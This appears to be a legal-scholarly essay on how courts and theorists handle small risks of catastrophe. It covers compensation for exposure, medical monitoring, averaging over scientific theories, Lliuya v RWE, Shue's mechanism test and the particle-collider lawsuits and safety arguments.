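Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone on Earth. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is eight. If each life is valued at an illustrative $10 million, the direct payment rule would entitle each person to one cent. The $80 million total is enough to make a laboratory reconsider the experiment, but distributing the payments would cost far more than that amount.

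It is also hard to believe that each of those eight billion people has suffered an injury. Every car journey and every lit stove imposes some small risk on somebody, so if every risk infringes a right, everyone is infringing other people's rights all the time. One response, which the philosopher Martin Smith calls the High Risk Thesis, is that people have a right only against high risks. A threshold would solve the problem of the one cent, but it has an awkward consequence for the sleeper. If her visitor picked a gun at random from a warehouse of revolvers with a billion chambers and one bullet among them, he would impose only a one-in-a-billion risk, but it would still be wrong for him to point it at her. This is partly because he has no good reason to do it, which the size of the risk does not reflect. Smith proposes judging a risk by how abnormal the harmful outcome would be as well as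 by how probable it is.

Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) offers a different way to decide which risks people must put up with. Two drivers on a road, or two aircraft in the same airspace, endanger each other about equally, and neither can complain of a risk that both impose. A pilot, however, endangers the people under the flight path, who do not endanger him. Fletcher argues that people should recover for injuries caused by such one-sided risks if the risks are greater in degree than, and different in kind from, those the victims impose in return. The experiment's risk is entirely one-sided. But his test compares what two parties do to each other, and a one-in-a-billion risk to any single person looks trivial. It is large only when added up across all eight billion people. Fletcher was also writing about people who had already been hurt, not people who had only been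 exposed to a risk.

Any account based on individual injuries also fails to distinguish a risk of killing everyone at once from separate risks to each person. A pollutant that gives each person a separate one-in-a-billion chance of dying will almost certainly kill a few people, probably between three and fourteen. The experiment, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, will almost certainly kill nobody. Each person faces the same risk in both cases and would receive the same cent in compensation. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is worse must therefore find a reason other than the injury to each person, and a public authority is better placed than a private claimant to act on that reason.

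### How courts treat exposure

Courts mostly refuse damages for exposure alone. Schwartz and Appel (2024) quote the Supreme Court of Kentucky's decision in *Wood v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2002), a suit over diet drugs: "With no injury there can be no cause of action". American judges disagree more about products with a dangerous defect that has not yet shown itself. According to Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, they are now so divided that claimants shop around for a friendly court. She opposes such claims because, she argues, risk alone does not set back any interest. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, challenge the general rule and suggest several remedies for careless conduct that has hurt nobody, including damages based on the risk.

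In federal courts the main obstacle is standing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit reporting company that had put misleading alerts on the files of 8,185 people, marking them as possible matches with a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the court held that those people had suffered a concrete harm similar to defamation. The other 6,332 had faced only the risk that a business would see their files, and they could not recover damages. The majority compared their situation to that of someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer.

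In the majority opinion, Justice Kavanaugh also used a comparison closer to a near miss, according to JD Supra. A woman drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives unhurt. She was at risk, but she has no grounds to sue. The majority left open whether fear of a known risk might itself count as a harm. That would not help the sleeper, but it might help people living near a laboratory.

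Congress cannot easily change this result. The U.S. Supreme Court imagined a statute that gave every American a right to clean air and water, along with $100 from any business that broke any pollution law anywhere. The Court concluded that people the pollution had not harmed still could not sue in federal court. A statute that paid every citizen a small sum for each reckless virus experiment would presumably fail for the same reason. Federal standing rules do not bind state courts, although those courts have their own injury requirements.

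A person exposed to a risk may, however, ask a federal court for an injunction to prevent the harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", a phrase the law firm Greenberg Traurig quotes from the opinion. Claimants have to show standing separately for each remedy, so the same risk can justify an order to stop an experiment but no damages. This makes sense if risk is not itself a harm. An injunction is useful because the harm may still happen, whereas damages for a danger that has passed would compensate the claimant for something that never happened to her.

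### Medical monitoring

American courts have come closest to compensating people for risk in toxic exposure cases. A person who has drunk contaminated water may feel well but need regular scans for years. If she can recover the cost of the scans from the polluter, she receives money before any disease appears.

States disagree about whether a person exposed to a risk can win an award without a present injury. The American Tort Reform Association's *American Law Institute Risks Overstepping Boundaries with Proposed Restatements*, which opposes such awards, estimates that about a third of states allow or appear to allow them, at least as many reject them, and the rest have no clear law.

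The American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements of the law many judges follow, has tried to settle the question. *ALI's Medical-Monitoring Proposal May Encourage Claims* (Fusco, Celender and Pence, 2023) reports that in May 2023 the institute's members failed to ratify a proposed rule on medical monitoring for people with no present bodily harm. The drafters had counted sixteen states and the District of Columbia as allowing recovery, which they called a slim majority of the states that had taken a position. Two years later, the American Law Institute's *Torts* (2025) announced that members had approved the finished volume, which covers medical monitoring. Restatements do not bind courts, so a claimant's chances still depend on her state.

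Medical monitoring awards give only limited support to the idea that risk is itself an injury. The claimant recovers the cost of scans, a real expense that the exposure forced on her, but gets nothing for the chance of cancer. The same approach could cover tests and quarantine for people who shared a train with an infected laboratory worker. It would not help people who face a remote chance of a future pandemic, because doctors would have nothing to test them for.

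### Paying people before they fall ill

Some scholars would make defendants pay for the chance of disease. Fischer describes two versions. In the first, which he calls proportional risk recovery, each exposed person immediately receives the damages she would be owed if she fell ill, multiplied by the probability that she will. In the second, the defendant puts the same money into an insurance fund or buys a policy, and only those who fall ill are paid.

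Suppose a factory exposes ten people to a toxin that gives each a 10 percent chance of a disease that would cause $100,000 of damage. In the table, we assume that exactly one person falls ill and can prove the cause.

| Rule | Person who falls ill | Each of the nine others | Factory pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000, after the illness |
| Payment at exposure | $10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000, at once |
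| Insurance fund | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000, at once |

Payment at exposure covers only a tenth of a sick person's loss, unless she spent her $10,000 on insurance. The fund gives the money to the people who get sick, and the factory cannot go bankrupt before paying. The fund therefore looks like the better design, but Fischer concludes that payment at exposure is the best overall of the proportional schemes. In his view, the exposure is the wrong each person has suffered, and this scheme compensates her for it. He also thinks it is the least likely to be adopted, because it departs furthest from existing law.

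Both schemes require an estimate of the risk before anyone is ill, and experts often disagree about it. In the litigation over Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, estimates of the added risk ranged from nothing to 120 percent above background. McCarthy cites this difficulty as a reason to keep the ordinary rule in most cases, since a court then needs to know only who was hurt and who caused it.

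Fischer's main objection is what he calls the probability paradox. If a factory's nickel gives someone a 30 percent chance of a lung cancer that would do $1 million of damage, the factory owes her $300,000. If six other polluters each expose her to a different carcinogen with the same risk, the combined risk is 92 percent, not 210 percent. Each polluter's share is then about 13 percent, and the factory owes only $131,000. It has less reason to take care because her surroundings are more dangerous. Fischer thinks most people would expect just as much care in both cases, though an economist might reply that it is sensible to spend more on protecting a clean lake than a filthy one.

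The paradox matters much less for catastrophes, because it depends on large probabilities. If seven laboratories each create a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic, the combined chance is almost exactly seven in 10,000, so each still owes nearly the full amount for its own risk. If payment were due before the event, the thirty firms that all escape liability under the doubling rule would also have to pay, since nobody would need to trace the disaster to one of them.

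Handfield and Pisciotta propose a hybrid that would also avoid the need to trace who caused an injury. Everyone who imposes a risk owes a contribution equal to the expected harm, but the money goes to whoever is injured. In their example, ten drivers each impose on each of the others a 5 percent risk of a $200 injury. Each driver owes $10 for each of the other nine, and an injured driver receives the full $200, no matter who hit her.

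Such pooling works when injuries are largely independent. If the ten risks in the factory example are independent, the chance that two or more people fall ill and the $100,000 fund runs short is about 26 percent, but a fund that covered many factories could cover the shortfall. A catastrophe strikes everyone at once. If the ten people share a single 10 percent risk, so that either all of them fall ill or none does, the fund will be either untouched or $900,000 short. For a one-in-10,000 chance of a $16 trillion pandemic, the laboratory would have to pay in $1.6 billion, or about 20 cents for each person alive. That charge might well stop the experiment, but if the experiment went ahead and caused the pandemic, the fund would cover one ten-thousandth of the loss.

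## How likely the harm must be, and how firmly that must be proved

The size of a risk is separate from the standard of proof, so a claimant who wants a court to act before a catastrophe may only have to show it is more likely than not that a 1 percent chance of catastrophe exists.

The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the likelihood of harm from the standard of proof in a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the permitted concentration from 10 parts per million to 1. According to the lead opinion, the agency first had to find that workplaces posed a significant risk, since a workplace can be safe without being free of risk. The agency had to show that such a risk more likely than not existed, but the chance of harm could be far below 50 percent. Justice Stevens thought a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand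 chance of death significant, but not a one-in-a-billion chance.

### Averaging over theories

Suppose scientists disagree about whether either of two experiments could cause a catastrophe. In case A, the court is 60 percent sure of a theory that puts the first experiment's risk at 1 percent. In case B, it is only 10 percent sure of a theory that puts the second experiment's risk at 50 percent. In both cases, the court thinks there is no risk if the theory is wrong.

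| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Court's confidence in the theory | 60% | 10% |
| Risk if the theory is right | 1% | 50% |
| Average risk | 0.6% | 5% |
| Risk the court acts on under the usual civil standard | 1% | 0 |

Under the usual standard, the court accepts the theory in A and rejects the one in B. In effect, it treats a 60 percent probability as certainty and a 10 percent probability as zero, even though by its own estimates B is about eight times as dangerous.

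This can lead to the wrong decision in both cases. Suppose each experiment could cause a $16 trillion loss, Pielke's figure for COVID-19, and stopping either one would cost $120 billion. In A, the court counts an expected loss of $160 billion and stops the experiment, even though the average over both possibilities is only $96 billion. In B, it counts no loss and lets the experiment proceed, even though the average is $800 billion.

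A court could instead average the risk across the theories, weighting each theory by the court's confidence in it. The best argument for this is that courts can only use probability relative to evidence. If so, doubt about a theory is already part of the risk. A court that is 10 percent sure of a theory giving a 50 percent chance of disaster believes that the chance of disaster is at least 5 percent, and it needs no further proof of that. The standard of proof would still apply to ordinary facts, such as which virus the laboratory used and whether its filters worked.

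Averaging also makes the result depend less on how a claimant words her case. Suppose the court gives a 30 percent probability to a theory that the risk is 1 percent, 30 percent to a theory that it is 3 percent, and 40 percent to there being no risk. She cannot prove either theory. But if she claims only that the risk is at least 1 percent, she wins, because the court is 60 percent sure of that. The average risk is 1.2 percent however she words her claim.

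The main objection to averaging across theories is that judges would need probabilities they don't have. Under the usual standard, a judge only decides whether a theory is more than 50 percent likely to be true. To average, she must decide whether a theory she disbelieves deserves 10 percent or 1 percent, and the expected loss changes tenfold with her answer. The problem is worse when the stakes are enormous. If a theory predicts that an experiment is certain to cause a $16 trillion loss, even a one-in-a-million chance that the theory is right gives an expected loss of $16 million. Claimants could then win orders with theories that hardly anyone believes, and defendants could reply with equally far-fetched theories that their experiment will save the world.

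Averaging can also be unfair to the defendant. In case B, the defendant would lose because of a theory the court thinks is 90 percent likely to be false. That seems an unacceptable basis for a conviction and a doubtful one for damages. It is easier to accept as a basis for an order delaying an experiment, because the order need not imply that anyone has done wrong.

Averaging does not require a court to count every theory, so the problem of far-fetched theories is not a reason to reject it. American judges already exclude expert evidence that rests on unreliable methods, and they could average over the theories that remain. The central difficulty in the lawsuits over particle colliders is deciding how much support a theory needs before a court counts it.

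### A graver harm needs less probability

Regulators have had more freedom than private claimants to act on unlikely harms. The leading American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), about lead in petrol. Congress had allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency ordered refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Harm from car exhaust was hard to show because people also took in lead from food and old paint, and nobody can tell where the lead in a person's blood came from. The manufacturers argued that the agency needed proof of actual harm, or at least of "probable" harm.

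The full court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and still leave it untouched. He wrote that danger has "reciprocal elements of risk and harm", so regulators may act on "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as a greater risk of a lesser one.

He relied on *Reserve Mining*, a 1975 ruling by another appeals court about a company that discharged asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior. Several towns drew their drinking water from the lake, and under an "acceptable but unproved medical theory", swallowing the fibres could cause cancer. Cancer is so serious that the judges treated the waste as a danger without finding harm probable. They gave the company a reasonable time to stop, rather than ordering it to stop at once, because the risk was somewhat remote. The ruling is close to case B because the judges acted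 on a theory they did not regard as proved.

Under *Ethyl*, a smaller probability is enough when the harm is grave, and the agency may base its estimate of that probability on a policy judgment about incomplete evidence, without proving it as a fact. A private claimant cannot count on either rule, because the judges were interpreting the word "endanger" in a particular statute. Another section of the same Act required an actual adverse effect on health before the agency could list a pollutant. In the benzene case four years later, the lead opinion required firmer proof of the risk under a different statute.

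Wright also described the risk that justifies regulation as "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, this means regulators may act once the expected loss reaches a fixed amount. If a 10 percent chance of 1,000 deaths (100 expected deaths) is enough, then so is a one-in-100,000 chance of 10 million deaths, or a one-in-80-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Wright left open how far the principle might reach. The case before him was easier, since it involved widespread lead poisoning and a risk the agency had called "significant".

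The same reasoning soon came up in government lawsuits as well as in rulemaking. Trilling (1981) discusses its use in hazardous waste cases, where the federal government had alleged an "imminent and substantial endangerment" in 59 of 61 actions under one statute.

Judges have also applied the sliding scale to standing. In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v Glickman* (1996), opponents of a plan to limit logging in a Montana forest argued that it would make severe wildfires more likely. The same appeals court that had decided *Ethyl* held that the more drastic an injury is, the smaller the increase in probability a claimant has to show. In *NRDC v EPA* (2006), the court let an environmental group challenge a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule gave each person a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000 of developing a non-fatal skin cancer. With nearly half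 a million members, the group could expect two or three of them to develop one.

The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Massachusetts v EPA* (2007) and allowed a state to challenge the agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The majority reasoned that a remote risk of catastrophe can still be real, although it also gave weight to the fact that the claimant was a state. These rulings decide only who may bring a case. The environmental group in *NRDC* went on to lose, so the 1 in 200,000 risk in that case does not show how large a risk must be for liability.

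A defendant may be liable for a very unlikely harm that has already happened if the same conduct also risked a likelier one. *Courting Disaster* (Weaver and Kysar, 2017) quotes a 1964 ruling on a flood along the Buffalo River. The judges saw no reason to excuse someone whose conduct carried "a large risk of small damage" from responsibility for greater damage of the same general sort just because it was improbable. A laboratory whose broken filters were likely to infect a technician might therefore be liable for a pandemic that began with the technician. But the ruling covered only damage to the same class of people, and a court could decide that laboratory staff and the rest of the world are different classes.

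### Lliuya v RWE

In *Lliuya v RWE*, a German regional appeal court, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), had to decide whether a small risk was large enough to support a private claim. The claimant, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, co-owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, about 25 kilometres from the glacial lake Palcacocha. In 1941 the lake broke through its natural dam, and the flood killed several thousand people. The lake held 10 to 12 million cubic metres of water in the late 1930s and more than 17 million in both 2009 and 2016, even though the authorities had built dams and drainage pipes.

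Lliuya sued the energy company RWE in 2015 because its subsidiaries' power stations had helped to warm the climate. He asked the court to declare that RWE must pay part of the cost of protecting his property from a flood, in proportion to its share of global emissions since 1965, which he first put at 0.47 percent and later at 0.38 percent. He also asked for half of what he had spent strengthening his house. Terra Daily reports that he sought €17,000 towards flood defences, which at 0.47 percent implies a total cost of about €3.6 million.

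Lliuya's claim rested on a section of the German Civil Code that protects owners against imminent interference with their property. According to CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*, whoever threatens the property must pay to remove the threat, regardless of fault. Lliuya therefore did not have to wait for a flood or show that RWE had been careless.

He did have to prove a concrete danger, which meant a sufficient probability of a flood within a reasonably short time. The judges accepted that a claimant can show a lower probability when more important interests are at stake. They looked no more than 30 years ahead. German public authorities plan for floods expected once in 100 years, but the judges thought that a private company should face liability only under stricter conditions. They also doubted that anyone could forecast the lake's condition more than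 30 years ahead. Because a flood could destroy the house and perhaps kill people in it, they did not choose a shorter period.

Two court-appointed experts estimated that the chance of a flood or mudslide endangering the property within 30 years was well below 3 percent. At the hearing in March 2025 they put it at 1 percent. According to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025), they expected that even if a flood reached the property, the water would be at most 20 centimetres deep and would leave the structure intact. They had ruled out a rockfall above the lake as a trigger, partly because none had occurred there in 83 years. Lliuya's own expert objected that warming permafrost was weakening the rock, and put the chance of a flood wave at 10 or even 20 percent.

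The judges followed their own experts and dismissed the claim. They added that doubling or quadrupling the 1 percent to allow for climate change, as Lliuya thought necessary, would not change the result.

The evidence established a risk of about 1 percent, and Lliuya lost because the judges considered that too small. This was a legal judgment that no expert could make for them, but they presented it as a failure of proof. Verfassungsblog's *Kein Problem des Zivilrechts* (2025) criticises them for retreating into the assessment of evidence. The judges did not say what figure would have been enough, though their remark about multiplying by four suggests that it is above 4 percent.

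The 30-year limit mattered less than the judges' decision to rely entirely on one set of experts. A 1 percent chance over 30 years is about one in 3,000 per year, which adds up to only about 3 percent over a century. By comparison, a once-in-a-century flood has a 26 percent chance of happening within 30 years. If the judges had given the 20 percent estimate from Lliuya's expert a one-in-four chance of being right, and otherwise accepted 1 percent, the weighted average would have been almost 6 percent.

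A private claim also limits how far the severity of the harm can lower the required probability. The judges considered what a flood would do to Lliuya's house and the people using it, but not the thousands of others it might kill in Huaraz. The EPA in *Ethyl*, by contrast, could consider the health of whole cities.

However, the judges agreed with Lliuya on most of the legal questions. They held that he could sue RWE alone, even though countless others had contributed. They also held that neither RWE's permits and emission certificates nor Germany's need for energy obliged him to tolerate the destruction of his home. It was enough that the threatened result was unlawful, even if running the power stations was legal.

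*Haftung für globale Emissionen* (2025), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), adds that the judges regarded RWE's contribution as significant, at 0.38 percent of industrial carbon dioxide emissions or 0.24 percent of the total. The trial court had considered this too little to matter. A share of that size is far too small to satisfy the doubling rule, but Lliuya was asking for only the same share of the costs.

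Since Lliuya lost on the facts, these points did not decide the case, and other German courts are free to disagree. According to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025), the judges did not assess the science that links emissions to the glacier, because the claim had already failed. They also left open whether the baseline should subtract the risk of a flood that an earthquake could cause without any climate change.

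Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, has since held that individual companies have no binding emissions budgets of their own (*Unterlassungsansprüche gegen einen Automobilhersteller bezogen auf das Inverkehrbringen von Pkw mit Verbrennungsmotor*, 2026). That case was a suit to stop a carmaker from selling combustion cars. The Hamm judges had already distinguished it from Lliuya's, because he wanted RWE to contribute to flood protection and did not ask it to stop emitting. A neighbour whose house is in more danger than Lliuya's might still win a claim like his.

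### Moving the burden of proof

Lliuya had to prove the danger himself. Strong versions of the precautionary principle would instead make the person who creates a risk prove that the activity is safe. Drug regulation already works roughly like this, since a manufacturer must show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it.

One reason to extend the approach is that a laboratory knows far more about its experiment than its neighbours do. If nobody has studied the danger, the ordinary rule favours the laboratory, so it has little reason to pay for a study. Moving the burden of proof to the laboratory gives it a reason to pay for one.

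Courts sometimes shift part of the burden of proof to the defendant. The Oberlandesgericht Hamm discusses a 1984 German case in which dust from a furnace damaged cars parked next door. The furnace's operator had to prove that its emissions were normal for the area and that it had taken every precaution it could reasonably afford. This is manageable because the operator knows what precautions it took.

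Proving that a catastrophe will not happen is much harder. To rule out a one-in-10,000 risk with 95 percent confidence by experience alone, a laboratory would need about 30,000 runs without an accident. If the risk were that large, those runs would have a 95 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. The laboratory has to rely instead on theory, tests of its equipment and records of smaller accidents, none of which can show that the risk is zero.

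This objection defeats any rule that demands proof of complete safety. It is weaker against a rule that specifies how much risk is acceptable, because a laboratory may well be able to show that its experiment's risk is more likely than not below one in 10,000.

But a reversed burden with that standard would not change the result in case A or case B. In A, the court is only 40 percent sure that there is no risk, so the laboratory fails to prove its experiment safe and has to stop. In B, the court is 90 percent sure, so the laboratory can carry on with the more dangerous experiment. To stop it, the law would have to require much firmer proof of safety or average over the theories. Who bears the burden matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced or scarce, as it may often be for a new technology.

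Stopping an activity can also create risks, for instance if a ban on virus research delays a vaccine, and someone must bear the burden of proof on those risks too. The statute in *Ethyl* placed it on the regulator. Before prohibiting an additive, the EPA had to find that the likely replacement would not endanger the public as much or more. The statute expressly required no other finding before the agency acted on health grounds.

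## The requirement that the mechanism of harm be understood

A court that averages over theories must first decide which theories deserve any weight, since anyone can describe a way for the world to end. It could exclude fanciful dangers by counting only those with an understood mechanism, meaning a causal route, supported by theory or evidence, from the act to the harm.

A test of this kind comes from the philosopher Henry Shue, in *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* (2010), an essay on climate change. He argues that people must act promptly and vigorously, without waiting for a precise probability, when three conditions hold:

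1. The possible losses are massive.
2. The losses are likely enough to matter, because the mechanism that would produce them is well understood and the conditions it needs are accumulating.
3. Prevention does not cost too much, given the size of the losses and other important demands on resources.

Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, calls the second condition the "anti-paranoia requirement". It would be a disaster if all the oxygen on Earth burst into flame, but nobody knows of a mechanism that could make this happen, so the test gives no reason to prepare for it.

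Shue was writing about what people alive today owe to later generations, not about who should pay damages or go to prison, though McKinnon borrows his threshold to help define a crime. Shue presents his conditions as jointly *sufficient*, so a danger that fails one of them may still call for action on other grounds. A rule of liability usually makes such conditions necessary, so the defendant wins if any is missing. Shue's argument does not support using his conditions that way.

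### Can a mechanism stand in for a number?

Shue starts from the fact that an unknown probability may be large. People tend to assume it is small, when they may simply lack the data to estimate it. If a loss would be massive and, for all anyone knows, may be likely, the only acceptable probability is one as close to zero as people can get at a reasonable cost. They can stop when further prevention becomes too expensive, or when they find compelling evidence that the probability is low.

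A probability estimate can also be less reliable than it seems. Before the first atomic bomb tests, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior member of the project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced this figure. In their original analysis, the Los Alamos physicists explained why the reaction would not sustain itself but gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made up his number "off the top of his head". In this case, studying the mechanism was much more useful than estimating a probability.

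A mechanism shows only that a harm is possible. Evidence that the cause is accumulating is meant to show that the harm is likely, but it does so only partly. If the water behind a dam rises every year, a flood is becoming more likely, but without knowing the dam's height, no one can tell whether the chance of a flood this year is one in 10 or one in 10,000. Accumulation is much stronger evidence when it will continue unless people intervene and enough of it is bound to cause the harm, as is roughly the case with carbon dioxide and rising seas.

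*Lliuya v RWE* shows that a danger can pass Shue's test and still be far too unlikely to satisfy a court. The Peruvian lake in that case had flooded the city before and had filled up again, so anyone applying Shue's second condition would probably have called another flood likely enough to matter. Yet the court accepted an estimate that the risk to the claimant's house was only 1 percent. This is consistent with Shue's view, since even a small chance of killing thousands of people may justify draining a lake.

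Signs of accumulation can also come too late. In his original essay, Shue accepted that his accumulation condition did not cover the most extreme climate events, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which the UN's climate panel did not expect this century. In 2014, researchers concluded that the collapse was already under way and irreversible, though it would probably take two or three centuries. If they were right, the last chance to prevent it had passed before most people noticed the danger. Shue took this as a powerful reason to act whenever his conditions are met. It is also a reason not to make accumulation a necessary condition, because a government that waited for signs of accumulation would have acted too late.

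### The collider lawsuits

The Large Hadron Collider, built by the European research organisation CERN near Geneva, smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Critics feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that could grow and swallow the Earth. An older worry was that a collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island, might produce a "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

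Kent lists five things that must all be true for a killer strangelet to destroy the Earth:

1. Strange matter, the exotic material in question, can be stable.
2. Negatively charged clumps of it can last.
3. The collider can make such clumps.
4. A clump can survive being slowed down by the matter around it.
5. It would then fuse with atomic nuclei in a runaway reaction.

Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing.

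This route is detailed, but it is not a well-understood mechanism in Shue's sense, because the best available theory counts against it. Adding detail can make the story more persuasive while making it less probable. If each of the five steps had a 10 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of the whole route would be one in 100,000. Most of the conditions also cannot accumulate. Engineers can increase the collision energy, but no number of experiments will change whether strange matter is stable. Shue's test therefore does not require anyone to shut down a collider, even though the loss would be total.

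In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al.* (2008), Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, arguing that the US government had to prepare an environmental impact statement before taking part. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because the American contribution to the project was too limited for the environmental statute to apply. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics.

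The claimants also lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in the unpublished ruling *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). According to the judges' reasoning on standing, reproduced in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), Wagner had to show a "credible threat of harm", and a speculative fear was not enough. At most, he had alleged that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". Under *Mountain States*, a graver injury needs a smaller increase in probability, but Wagner would still have had to show some increase.

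A woman in Germany asked the courts to make her government use its membership of CERN to prevent the experiments. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), the country's constitutional court, rejected her complaint as insufficiently substantiated. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that the judges found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". She had to explain how the experiments could cause the damage she feared, however great that damage might be.

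That is a mechanism requirement, though a much weaker one than Shue's, because a complainant can give a coherent account of a danger that scientists do not understand well. The unproved medical theory that was enough in *Reserve Mining*, the Lake Superior case, falls between the two.

### Why a safety argument may not be enough

Kent criticises the assurances physicists gave about the Brookhaven collider, which might seem to settle the matter if the claimants cannot describe a credible mechanism of harm. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the Moon or converting stars into strange matter at any noticeable rate. Two groups of physicists used this to calculate upper limits on the risk. One group's main limit was two in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, which it described as "safe and stringent".

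Kent multiplied this limit by the world's population, then about six billion, and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit allowed for 60,000. In the first version of its paper, that group had said that even a limit of one in 5,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but it withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them. Kent doubts that anyone would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He also compares the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, under which a risk of killing about five people is unacceptable if it is higher than one in a million per year. By the same standard, the risk of killing everyone alive could be no higher than about one in a quadrillion (a million billion) per year.

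The figure of 120 deaths assumes that the risk is as high as the limit allows. Given certain assumptions, the survival of the Moon and stars shows that the risk is no higher than that limit. The true risk may be zero, and it is zero if current physics is right. Kent argues that anyone who relies on the limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the limit. A court would therefore be wrong to treat two in 100 million as either the probability of catastrophe or proof of safety. The group that derived the higher limits eventually relied mainly on its theoretical arguments, which Kent considers defensible.

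Theoretical arguments can be wrong too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

*P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)*

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. That makes the total about a thousand times the reported risk. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a number is much smaller than the chance that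 the number is wrong.

Serious mistakes happen in high-stakes physics. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The argument in one of the Brookhaven safety papers had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, far above the risk the paper reported. The safety case had a gap because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed any other outcome. Researchers corrected this five years after the collider started running and still found the risk to be below one in a trillion per year.

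The hardest quantity to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as an example. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk is tolerable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15 percent. They think assuming so low a figure without a substantive argument would be overly bold.

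They may be asking too much here. A mistake in an argument that something is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous. If an engineer's proof that a bridge will stand contains an error, the bridge will usually stand anyway. If nobody can credibly explain how the harm would happen, 0.15 percent could easily be too high. Ord and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why their reasoning does not forbid dropping pencils. No plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause catastrophe.

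A safety case is stronger if it does not depend on a single argument. The main study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider offers three. Black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then be a fair test of the danger. If they lost their charge too, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar black holes would already have destroyed certain dense stars that still exist. If three independent arguments each had a one-in-100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But arguments that share assumptions can fail together, so the real chance is probably higher.

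### How a judge could decide without mastering the physics

In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) considers what a judge should do if a collider case gets past the procedural obstacles. No case had done so by then. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because CERN has immunity in Switzerland, and the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to intervene, without giving reasons.

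American judges can order a temporary halt to an activity if the claimant raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more without the order than the defendant would with it. A claimant who alleges that the activity could end the world easily meets the second condition. The judge must still decide whether the questions are serious, and she may have to hear the request within days, without being able to check the equations behind the claim herself.

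Johnson cites a 1946 Kentucky case as support for intervening. A railway wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge thought a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train, but the appeal court reversed his decision, declaring that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The case helps the collider's critics less than that sentence suggests, because everyone knew how a landslide could kill train passengers and only the odds were in doubt.

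The usual rules for screening expert evidence do not help much either. Under these rules, a court considers whether an expert's theory can be tested, but the only conclusive test of the black-hole theory might destroy the Earth. The court also considers whether scientists generally accept the theory, but the claimants' complaint is that those scientists have misjudged the danger of their own experiment.

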